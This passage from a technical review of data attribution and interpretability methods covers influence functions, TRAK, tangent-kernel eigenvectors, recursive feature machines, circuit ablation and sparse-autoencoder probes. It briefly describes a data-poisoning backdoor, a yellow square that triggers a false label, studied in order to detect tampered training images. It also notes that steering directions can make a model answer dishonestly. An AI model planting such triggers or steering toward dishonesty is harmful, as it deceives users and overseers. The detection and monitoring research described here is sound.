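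Influence functions have another problem when a network fits its training data perfectly. In the two-point example with squared error, both errors are zero, so ∇ℓᵢ is zero and the estimated effect of deleting either example is zero. This estimate is correct for a small reduction in an example's weight, because the function still passes through both points, but wrong for deletion, which changes the output at x = 0.5 by 0.237 or 0.970. Yeh and colleagues report a similar problem in practice. For over 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images they examined, the influence of every training image was exactly zero, which they attribute to regions where the loss is flat. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several further studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

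### TRAK and the retraining test

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a kernel machine and attributes the kernel machine's predictions to training examples. It first approximates the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. This is the assumption behind lazy training, applied after training has finished. An example's features are then its parameter gradient ∇f(xᵢ), and the network becomes a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier for which statisticians have a good estimate of how deleting a training example changes the predictions.

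Since the gradients can have billions of entries, the method multiplies them by a random matrix P to get much shorter vectors φ(x) = Pᵀ∇f(x). This approximately preserves their dot products. The score of example i for a query x is

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(xᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

where Φ stacks the short vectors of all training examples and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct class on example i. Park and colleagues average the pieces of this formula over several networks trained on random subsets of the data. Finally, they shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

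The usual estimate for logistic regression also divides by a term that corrects for an example's effect on its own prediction. Park and colleagues leave it out because it made little difference in their experiments. But the corresponding term for squared error matters in the two-point example. If we add a very small penalty on the weights, the estimated effect of deleting the left example is close to the true 0.237 with the term and close to 0 without it.

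Park and colleagues evaluate attribution methods with a test they call the linear datamodeling score. They draw random subsets of the training set, retrain the model on each, and record its output for a given query. The attribution method predicts the output for a subset by summing the scores of its examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. In their experiments, they drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, trained five networks on each to average out randomness, and used 2,000 queries.

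On this test, TRAK did about as well as datamodels while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. The datamodels method fits the scores directly to the outputs of retrained networks, and it can require tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Standard influence functions did much worse than either method.

This test is far better than checking whether the listed examples look relevant, but a high score requires only that the predicted outputs be in the right order. In the two-point example, the two half-size subsets contain one example each. At x = 0.5 the true outputs after retraining are −0.325 and 0.882, and the contributions predict −0.375 and 1.021. The contributions get a perfect score because the order is right, although both numbers are wrong. Park and colleagues also took their queries from the validation set, so their results are about inputs much like the training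 data.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a different kind of test, which checks whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. For language models, these examples might be sentences that state the fact in question.

Scores are averaged over networks because two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can behave quite differently. Park and colleagues note that the data, by definition, can't explain this difference. Averaging makes the scores more stable, but the averaged scores describe what the training procedure tends to do with the data, whereas an inspector usually has one particular network, whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs may depend heavily on its seed.

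### How well a kernel machine imitates a trained network

Attribution through a kernel machine is only as good as the kernel machine's approximation of the network. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this approximation in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They computed several kernels from trained networks, fitted a linear classifier on each kernel using the network's training data, and compared the classifier's outputs on test data with the network's.

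The full empirical tangent kernel of a classifier compares every pair of examples for every pair of classes, which makes 250 billion numbers for 50,000 images and ten classes. The main approximation compares gradients only within the same class score, sums the results over classes, and divides by the lengths of the gradients, so that every example has a similarity of 1 with itself. The other kernels tested were this one without the division, two randomly projected versions, one built from the features of several layers, and one built from the last layer's features alone, which is the kernel behind representer points.

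They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, computed on the probability of the correct class. τ is 1 if the two models put all the test inputs in the same order, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Kernel | ResNet-18, small photographs | BERT, grammatical or not |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel added up over classes | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Same, without dividing by length | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Same as the first, randomly projected | 0.74 | 0.80 |
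| Gradients of the summed scores, projected | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Features from several layers | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Features from the last layer | 0.63 | 0.52 |

BERT is an early transformer language model, here trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The first kernel had the highest τ on both networks. Its τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across the eight combinations of network and dataset that Engel and colleagues tried. A value of 0.78 means that the kernel machine and the network order about 89 per cent of pairs of inputs the same way. The projected version is nearly as good and takes 1.1 hours for ResNet-18 instead of 389.

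However, the best kernel depends on the measure. Engel and colleagues also checked how often each kernel machine made the same mistakes as the network. On BERT, the last-layer kernel did best on this measure (0.91, compared with 0.67 for the first kernel), although its τ was among the lowest.

Engel and colleagues also tested what happens when the inputs change. They added a yellow square to a tenth of the training images and gave those images a chosen false label, so the network learned to give that label to anything with a yellow square. On ordinary test images, the last-layer kernel machine was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the network. On test images with the square, it produced the false label 81 percentage points less often than the network did. It therefore failed to reproduce the network's most important flaw, and the results on ordinary test images gave little sign of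 this. The first kernel had the highest τ on ordinary images (0.64), but on images with the square its τ was 0.57, lower than that of the projected kernel that needed the least computation (0.67).

The same experiment is one of the clearest successes for attribution. For each test image, Engel and colleagues looked up the five most similar training images and flagged the test image if at least three of them had been tampered with. With every kernel except the last-layer one, this caught nearly all the test images with squares and almost no others. The yellow square is immediately visible in the retrieved images.

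Most predictions don't have such a simple source. With the first kernel, Engel and colleagues never found a few training examples that dominated the sum. The highest-ranked images contributed little compared with the thousands of others, and the researchers warn that showing only the top few can mislead. Park and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that each prediction depends on only a few examples, and rely on it when setting small scores to zero.

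These findings may not conflict. Engel and colleagues attribute the spread to dividing the gradients by their lengths, and found much less spread in the kernels without this step. The two groups also measure different things, since an example's contribution to a sum can differ greatly from the effect of deleting it. Still, an inspector with a short list of influential examples should check how much of the total the list accounts for.

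### Language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their main obstacle was the size of the Hessian. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its share of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which builds on a product of two much smaller matrices. For this layer, the two matrices have 34 million entries together.

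The researchers found that in larger models, the influential training sequences were related to the query in more abstract ways. Unexpectedly, when they reversed the order of the key phrases, a sequence's estimated influence fell to almost zero. For example, a sentence that names a country and then its capital would have little influence on a query that names the capital first. If the estimates are right, what these models learn from a sentence may not carry over even to a simple rearrangement of it.

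Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier studies of influence in language-model pretraining assumed that influence functions worked. They tested this assumption on models small enough to retrain, with training sets of up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used filters to find sentences with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself"), and trained one model with the sentences they found and one without. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly for those items.

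Among the ten highest-ranked sentences, the share with the target property was at most 86 per cent for phrases like "there are few cars", 51 per cent for two other grammatical patterns, 35 per cent for facts, and 30 per cent for reflexives. A keyword search found the reflexives every time, but did worse than influence functions on most other properties. The version of influence functions with the most detailed approximation of the Hessian did best on grammar, and the version with no Hessian correction was the weakest throughout.

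Sindlinger and colleagues argue that most of the other highly ranked sentences about grammar were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". That seems reasonable, but they chose the categories of indirect evidence after reading the retrieved sentences, and sentences with "his" are common. It would help to know how often randomly chosen sentences fall into the same categories.

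For facts, 66 per cent of the top-ranked sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names involved, for example Paris but not France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Of all the top-ranked sentences, 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these mentioned a correct name. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to normalising the scores by gradient length, which raises the weight of a single name in a very short text.

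The retraining may be more informative than the rankings. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts for which its training data offered enough evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and many that mentioned only one, then retrained the model. The retrained model failed on 261 of these facts but still got the other 400 or so right. Its knowledge therefore didn't depend only on the sentences that seemed to teach it. The filter may have missed some sentences, or the model may have guessed well from related facts.

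All of these results come from one architecture and a single seed per training run, so they may not hold for much larger models, where the evidence isn't very encouraging. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents that supported a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites findings that influence estimates in language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. It proposes rewriting the influential examples as another way to act on the estimates.

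### Which examples, but not which rule

Even perfect attribution to training examples would not fully explain a model's extrapolation. In the two-point example, the linear and cubic kernels divide the output equally between the same two examples, yet give 5 and 125 at x = 5. Deleting one example doesn't distinguish the kernels either, because each kernel still produces the same function as before from the remaining example. The predictions differ because each kernel fits a different rule to the examples, which a list of examples can't show.

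Real networks have the same problem. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that networks with equal performance on the training data can compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore generalise differently. The hundred small networks that agreed on their training inputs but disagreed between those inputs are a simple case. They all learned from the same examples, so we can't tell from a list of those examples how each network will behave.

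Attribution can still suggest what the rule might be. The retrieved images with yellow squares share an obvious feature, and the four mislabelled antelopes point to a specific confusion. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is distinctively useful for explanation, since the examples that influenced a model most aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. But someone has to notice the shared feature and then test the suspected rule on inputs where it would change the prediction.

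Removing data and retraining is one such test, and it can reveal extrapolation directly. Sindlinger and colleagues describe how Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training set. The trained models could still handle such phrases, which lay outside the support of their training data, apparently because they had learned from related ones. Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into the training text. Their models learned a pattern from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore wonder whether models like Misra and Mahowald's had learned something general or were relying on word combinations that survived the filtering. A list of influential examples might not settle this, since related phrases could appear on it in either case.

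## Reading learned features out of a kernel

A list of influential examples doesn't show which rule a model learned from them. In a kernel machine the rule comes from the kernel, so one could inspect the kernel instead. Its similarities among 1,000 inputs form a table with a million entries, far too many to read. But a few patterns often account for most of the table, and standard linear algebra can find them.

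### The patterns in a table of similarities

Let K be the table of similarities among N inputs. An eigenvector of K is a list v of N numbers that K only rescales, so Kv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Since v gives each input a number, it can act as a feature. For example, the numbers might be high for photographs taken at night and low for photographs taken by day.

In the two-point example, the Gaussian kernel has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 1.135 and the eigenvector (−1, 1) with eigenvalue 0.865. The linear kernel has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 0 and 2. The first is 0 because a multiple of x can't take the same nonzero value at −1 and 1.

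Eigenvalues determine how fast a network learns each pattern, at least in lazy training with squared error. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the error along a pattern v with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t the training time. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, then by the time the error along the pattern with the smaller eigenvalue has halved, the error along the other has fallen by a factor of 1,024.

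When the kernel changes during training, its eigenvectors can show what the network learned. In the four-parameter network that learned y = x₁, the patterns x₁ and x₂ on the four training inputs both start with an eigenvalue of 0.08. By t = 5, the eigenvalue is 7.96 for x₁ and 0.07 for x₂. Even without the network's formula, someone could tell from the leading eigenvector that the network had come to rely on the first coordinate.

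### Shortcuts

A network's leading pattern may not be the one its designers wanted. Lim and colleagues study shortcut features, which accompany the correct label in most of the training data but not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95 per cent of the training photographs of each type show the bird against its usual background. A network can therefore do well in training by using the background, but the backgrounds are evenly mixed in the test set.

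Their theory covers linear networks, whose tangent kernel in the infinite-width limit is proportional to the dot product x·x′. The training data form clusters, and cluster k has a share πₖ of the data and a centre μₖ. Let s be the average variance within the clusters. If the centres are perpendicular to one another, the direction of each centre gives an eigenfunction, which is the counterpart of an eigenvector for a whole distribution. Its eigenvalue is s + πₖ‖μₖ‖², and the best linear function gives that direction a weight of size

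πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

Suppose two clusters with opposite labels contain 95 and 5 per cent of the data, their centres are at distance 1 from the origin, and s is 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the larger cluster's direction seven times as fast. The final weights are 0.90 and −0.33, so an input with equal amounts of both features scores 0.57 and gets the larger cluster's label. If s were 0.001, the weights would be 0.999 and −0.980, and the same input would score only 0.02. The advantage the larger cluster keeps after training therefore depends on the scatter within clusters as well as on their sizes.

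Lim and colleagues prove that a shortcut can dominate even when training penalises a classifier's tendency to push training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Earlier work had blamed shortcuts mainly on this tendency.

For nonlinear networks, their evidence is experimental. They split the output of a small ReLU image network into one part per eigenvector and mapped which pixels affected each part. The leading parts depended on a small corner patch when most images of one class had one, and on the background in Waterbirds. In experiments that included ResNet-18, shortcut features matched the leading eigenfunctions better than the intended features did, although the shortcuts predicted the correct labels less well.

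The leading eigenvectors of a network's kernel can help us reason about how it will extrapolate. If they sort bird photographs by background, the network may well misclassify a duck in a forest. But an intended feature that most examples share would also have a large eigenvalue, so recognising a pattern as a shortcut requires knowing that it won't hold outside the training data.

### The algorithm inside a transformer

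The best way to test whether eigenvectors reveal what a network learned is to try them on a network researchers already understand. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered the one-layer transformer described earlier that learned to add modulo 113. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs jumped late, after about 10,000 passes over the data, which researchers call grokking.

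The network represents a number a as an angle wa, encoded by cos(wa) and sin(wa), for each of a few frequencies w = 2πk/113. It combines these values for a and b using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), then scores each possible answer c by summing cos(w(a+b−c)) over the frequencies.

A single frequency would barely separate the answers, because the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. This network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

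A weighted sum of these five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also found that the waves built up gradually before accuracy jumped, which happened as weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the parameters) removed what the network had memorised.

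### Do the eigenvectors match?

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) proposes that the leading eigenvectors of a trained network's tangent kernel track the features it has learned. Lin calls this a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture" because the theory that inspired it applies to lazy training, and the networks Lin tested weren't trained in that regime.

The first test used a network with one hidden layer of 512 squaring units, trained to add modulo 29 on 70 per cent of the 841 possible pairs. Earlier work had shown that such networks use all 14 available frequencies. When the kernel was computed on all 841 pairs, its eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. Fifty-six is the number expected from two families of 28 waves, each with a sine and a cosine for every frequency.

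Lin then measured how much of each family of waves lay in the space spanned by each group of eigenvectors. A perfect match would score 28, and random vectors scored about 1.8. The first group scored 27.54 for the waves in a. The second scored 26.53 for the waves in a + b, which the network needs to compute the answer.

The match with the first group is there before training, so it is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The network receives each number as a row of 29 slots, with a 1 in one slot and 0 in the rest. Part of the kernel is therefore zero unless two inputs share a number, and Lin shows that this symmetry is enough to produce waves in a and b. The second group's match with a + b started small and rose fastest around when accuracy on unseen pairs began to jump. An inspector needs to compare the trained network with the untrained one to tell learned patterns from built-in ones.

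Lin also trained a small transformer on the same task. It used only two frequencies, which depended on the random seed. Lin computed a separate kernel for each of several weight matrices, and the kernels' five leading eigenvectors scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 for the expected waves. The match was weaker for four other seeds, especially where the network had learned the task less well. In a run with 67 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs, the last layer scored 4.36 out of 8.

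Some of these matches could mostly be found without the tangent kernel. For the transformer's last two weight matrices, the kernel contains little more than dot products of the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, would give nearly the same patterns. Kernels for earlier weights also reflect how later layers use the activations, so they could reveal more than PCA does.

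### A kernel machine that learns features

An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed kernel and can't learn features. The recursive feature machine, which Radhakrishnan, Belkin and two co-authors published in 2024, removes this restriction. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues applied it to modular arithmetic in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024).

The kernel contains an adjustable matrix M, for example

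k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L)

where L is a constant. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives the usual Gaussian kernel. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training examples exactly by kernel regression, which gives a function f.
2. At each training example, compute the gradient of f with respect to the input, and multiply the gradient by its own transpose. This outer product is a table of the products of every pair of slopes. Average the tables over all examples.
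3. Replace M with the square root of this average.

These gradients are with respect to the input, whereas the tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to a network's parameters. The new M stretches the directions in which the output changes quickly and shrinks those in which it hardly changes. For example, if f(x) = x₁, every gradient is (1, 0), so the next kernel does not depend on x₂.

For addition modulo 61, each input has 122 slots, 61 for each number. Nothing in this encoding indicates that 3 is next to 4. The machine's training error was zero in every round, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then jumped to 100 per cent. Explanations of grokking that depend on gradient descent or on the size of a network's weights can't be general, because this machine doesn't use gradient descent and has no network weights.

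The learned M is a 122 × 122 matrix with a visible pattern. The block that relates the first number's slots to the second's has diagonal stripes, because its entries depend only on the difference between the two numbers, or only on their sum, counted around the cycle from 0 to 60. A matrix whose entries depend only on the difference is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves around the cycle, like those in the transformer.

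To test whether these stripes were what mattered, Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a matrix whose stripes had random values, then trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on the result. It outperformed the recursive feature machine, so the stripes' particular values hardly matter. The transformation also helped neural networks. With 17.5 per cent of the pairs used for training, networks given transformed inputs reached 100 per cent accuracy within several hundred passes over the data, while networks given the original inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

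Ordinary networks learned similar stripes without this help. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the pairs and compared WᵀW, where W is the first-layer weight matrix, with the square root of the network's average gradient outer product. The correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96 for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Some correlation is unavoidable because the gradients of such a network are computed from W. This doesn't explain the stripes, however.

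### How close is the match?

Mallinar and colleagues also prove a theorem about subtraction that links kernel machines to the Fourier algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found in the transformer. They choose a striped M by hand for each possible answer and train a machine with the kernel (xᵀMx′)² on all p² pairs, where p is the modulus. They conclude that the trained machine is equivalent to the Fourier algorithm, and that kernel machines and networks therefore also behave alike on inputs with arbitrary numbers in the slots.

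The end of the proof loses a term that matters for such inputs. Call the two halves of the input u and v. The Fourier algorithm's score for an answer c is the sum of the products uₐv_b over all pairs with a − b = c (modulo p). Solving the kernel regression gives this score plus

[(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/2 − (Σuₐ)(Σv_b)] / (p + 1)

The extra term is zero for ordinary inputs, which have a single 1 in each half. But if all 122 slots contain a 1, the Fourier algorithm gives every answer a score of 61 and the kernel machine gives every answer 1.97. The term is the same for every answer, so both methods rank the answers identically on any input.

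The theorem doesn't cover the machine that Mallinar and colleagues trained, which learned a single M from only some of the pairs. The theorem also uses every frequency, whereas the transformer used five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that simple networks use all the frequencies and one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings leads to different circuits. The paper argues that networks trained on modular addition still share one algorithm at a more abstract level.

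Mallinar and colleagues also point out that modular addition has a solution that depends on only four directions in the 122-dimensional input space, but neither their networks nor their kernel machines learned it. This solution agrees with the learned ones on every valid pair but can differ on other inputs.

### Readable only in the right order

Kernel machines aren't always opaque, as this example shows. The recursive feature machine is a weighted sum over training examples, like any other kernel machine, and nobody could work out its rule from the weights. But its kernel is a short formula with one matrix, and the symmetry the machine learned is visible in that matrix. The tangent kernel of a large network has no comparably short description.

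But even a small matrix can be unreadable. When Mallinar and colleagues trained their machine on multiplication, it generalised just as well, but M had no recognisable pattern within its blocks. The stripes appeared only when they reordered the rows and columns by discrete logarithm. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so the reordering turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵, which equals 2.

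The same thing happened with transformers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes earlier findings that multiplication needs a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. The paper analyses a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, using waves in the discrete logarithm of the numbers instead of in the numbers themselves. Only a few of these waves mattered, and the model multiplied by adding logarithms, so the earlier impression of complexity came from the choice of waves.

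Group theory already describes the hidden structure in multiplication, but nobody has a comparable theory of conversation or medical images. Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that hidden structure may therefore be hard to identify in other domains. Their measures of progress have the same limitation. M was already moving steadily towards its final form while accuracy on unseen pairs was still near zero. An observer who didn't know about the stripes or have the finished M for comparison could not have seen this, and would have had no warning of the jump in accuracy.

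Theory can sometimes predict what a network will learn. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer whose parameters start very close to zero. At first the hidden units are too small to affect the output, and each one turns towards a direction that correlates with the remaining error. Eventually one grows large enough to affect the output, the error drops, and the process repeats with the error that remains. For modular addition with hidden units that square their input, the theory predicts that the network learns its waves in order of coefficient size, largest first.

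### Language models

Lin estimates that the gradients needed to compute a language model's tangent kernel would fill 40,000 gigabytes for 1,000 passages, 100 possible next words and 100 million parameters. Lin avoids storing them with the Lanczos method, which finds the kernel's leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying the kernel by a vector. About 50 multiplications give 25 approximate eigenvectors.

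Lin tried this on Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters, using 1,024 short passages from a collection of simple stories. The method produced 25 eigenvectors for each of 18 layers. For each of 14 grammatical features of the next word, such as whether it was a noun, Lin picked the best-matching eigenvector on half the passages and tested it on the other half. The score was the probability that a passage with the feature would rank above one without it, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

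The scores ranged from 0.76 for determiners (words like "the") to 0.9995 for infinitives. PCA on the model's activations did worse on 13 of the 14 features. Over four random selections of passages, the eigenvectors scored higher than PCA in 49 of 55 comparisons, though often narrowly, as with the past tense (0.957 against 0.951). Some of the difference may arise because the kernel also draws on activations inside each layer, while PCA used only the activations that each layer passes on.

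Lin needed grammatical labels to pick these eigenvectors. Without labels, someone has to read the passages that score highest and guess what they share. For one eigenvector, the top 20 passages all stop just before a verb, and Lin names the eigenvector after infinitives. But the passages also stop just after words such as "to", "can" or "didn't", so the pattern could equally be about the preceding words. The two descriptions predict different behaviour on text that fits only one of them.

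The patterns also depend on the chosen passages. Lin selected equal numbers for eight parts of speech, which makes grammatical patterns more likely to appear in the leading eigenvectors. With the kernel x·x′, for example, the leading eigenvector tracks x₁ when the inputs are spread mainly along x₁ and x₂ when they are spread mainly along x₂. A feature that hardly varies among the chosen inputs will have a tiny eigenvalue, even if it dominates the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Lin also notes that the evidence is correlational, since no experiment tested whether changing an eigenvector's pattern inside a model changes the model's output.

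Recursive feature machines need less computation than the tangent kernel because researchers fit them to a language model's activations instead of its gradients. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) start with prompts labelled by whether they contain a concept, such as a hallucinated (made-up) answer. They train a recursive feature machine on each layer's activations to predict the label, and take the leading eigenvectors of M as the concept's directions. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough.

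They compared this with simpler methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. In one test, they learned directions from hallucinated answers to questions, then used them to detect hallucinations in more general responses.

| Accuracy in detecting hallucinations (per cent) | Answers to questions | General responses, reused directions |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 |
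| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 78.6 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 71.0 |
| Recursive feature machines, all layers combined by linear regression | 93.7 | 84.6 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 84.0 |

With a single layer, the recursive feature machine had the lowest accuracy on the original task but transferred best to the new one. Ordinary linear regression transferred almost as well when it could use all the layers. The ranking on the original task was therefore a poor predictor of which directions would transfer.

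These directions come from a separate kernel machine trained on the language model's activations, so they show what information the model contains, which may differ from what it uses. Beaglehole and colleagues also add a direction to the activations at every layer while the model writes, which can make it write in Shakespearean English, for example, or give dishonest answers. This steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction when it isn't steered.

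Researchers have since used the method to steer language models. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the leading eigenvector of the average gradient outer product as a steering direction, and *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) includes this approach among five ways of extracting a steering direction. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists other applications, including monitoring AI models and making predictions from tabular data. For steering and monitoring, researchers must first choose a concept and label prompts for it, so they would miss a feature that nobody has thought of.

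## Whether circuits and sparse features explain behaviour beyond the data studied

A direction found in a language model's activations shows what information the model contains, but not how the model uses it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how by breaking the network's computation into parts. Its best results, such as the modular-addition circuit, read like short programs, which we could use to predict what the network does on any input if they were correct for all inputs. But researchers find and test circuits on particular inputs, and a description that is right for those may be wrong for others.

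### Finding a circuit

Researchers first look for internal variables, such as a direction in the activations that tracks whether a bracket is open. They then work out which earlier parts of the network compute each variable and which later parts use it, and link these parts into a circuit. Finally, they test the circuit by ablation.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three common kinds of ablation. Zero ablation replaces a part's activations with zeros, mean ablation replaces them with their average over a dataset, and interchange ablation replaces them with the same part's activations on a different input.

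Interchange ablation replaces a module's output on one input with its output on another. In one demonstration, a transformer that classifies sounds processed a recording of a vacuum cleaner, and its activations were saved. It then processed a recording of rain, but with the output of its first feed-forward module replaced by the saved one. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the transformer changed its answer from rain to vacuum cleaner. Replacing only the second module's output, or only the third's, also changed the answer.

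These early modules carry information that the network uses to tell the two recordings apart. The test doesn't show what they compute or whether they would matter as much for telling a vacuum cleaner from a hairdryer.

Ablation can also miss important parts. If two parts compute the same value and the next layer takes the larger of the two, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both may ruin the output. Zero ablation can itself make the network extrapolate, because later layers may never have received zeros from that part during training.

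### What the method assumes

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists three working assumptions that many researchers in this field share. The first is that networks encode the state of internal variables, or features, in their activations. The second is that successive layers combine these features in circuits. The third is that the circuits together implement algorithms that people can understand to some extent.

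The paper also names four more specific assumptions. Linear representability means features correspond to directions in the activations, and locality means features and circuits occupy particular parts of the network. Sparsity means each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs. Compositionality means complex computations consist of simpler modules. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training to establish when these assumptions hold.

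Domingos's formula might suggest that a network is a diffuse sum of similarities to its training examples. A long sum over examples can still implement a short algorithm, as the recursive feature machine for modular addition showed. The assumptions might fail, however, when the sum over features is also long.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1, with signs that vary between inputs like coin flips. The output's magnitude is then typically about 100. Ablating any one term changes the output by only 1, so no term looks important. A researcher who understands 9,000 of the terms will still typically be wrong by about 32, a third of the output's usual magnitude, because the other 1,000 terms add up to roughly √1000. On an unusual input where the missing terms all have the same sign, the error is 1,000.

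The modular-addition transformer is close to the opposite extreme, since five frequencies account for nearly all of its output. It isn't clear where language models fall between the two extremes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle these directions. It rewrites a vector of activations x as a few active features out of a very large number:

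h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The vector h contains the features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from them. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute values. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most features to zero. Researchers or a language model then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature.

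Neither term in a sparse autoencoder's training objective directly rewards finding the variables that the model itself uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features they knew. The conference version of their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

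The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. If the activations in that data are always zero along some direction, the autoencoder can omit that direction from its reconstructions without losing accuracy. It will then omit it on new inputs too, even if the model relies on it there.

### Testing sparse features under distribution shift

In 2025, two groups tested whether sparse features improve probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect something about its input. An ordinary probe can use every direction in the activations, including ones that match the training labels only by coincidence. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features might avoid those directions and be more accurate on out-of-distribution inputs.

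In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks and ran their main tests on the open language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several probing methods, once with sparse-feature probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a sparse-feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. The probes also didn't help when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

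For eight tasks, the researchers changed the test inputs, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. They compared logistic regression on the activations with a probe on the features of an autoencoder, which had about 131,000 features with about 114 active at a time. Logistic regression on the activations generalised better overall.

To find out why sparse-feature probes had done badly on some tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues built probes from eight features each for three of those tasks. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. For detecting the phrase "living room", it ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature about scientific experiments last. On two tasks, keeping only the top feature improved the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 and 0.052, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1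 is perfect. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the third probe needed all eight features, but they also report that pruning raised its score by 0.077, which would suggest that it didn't.

Kantamneni and Engels report in the blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until compared with a strong enough simple method.

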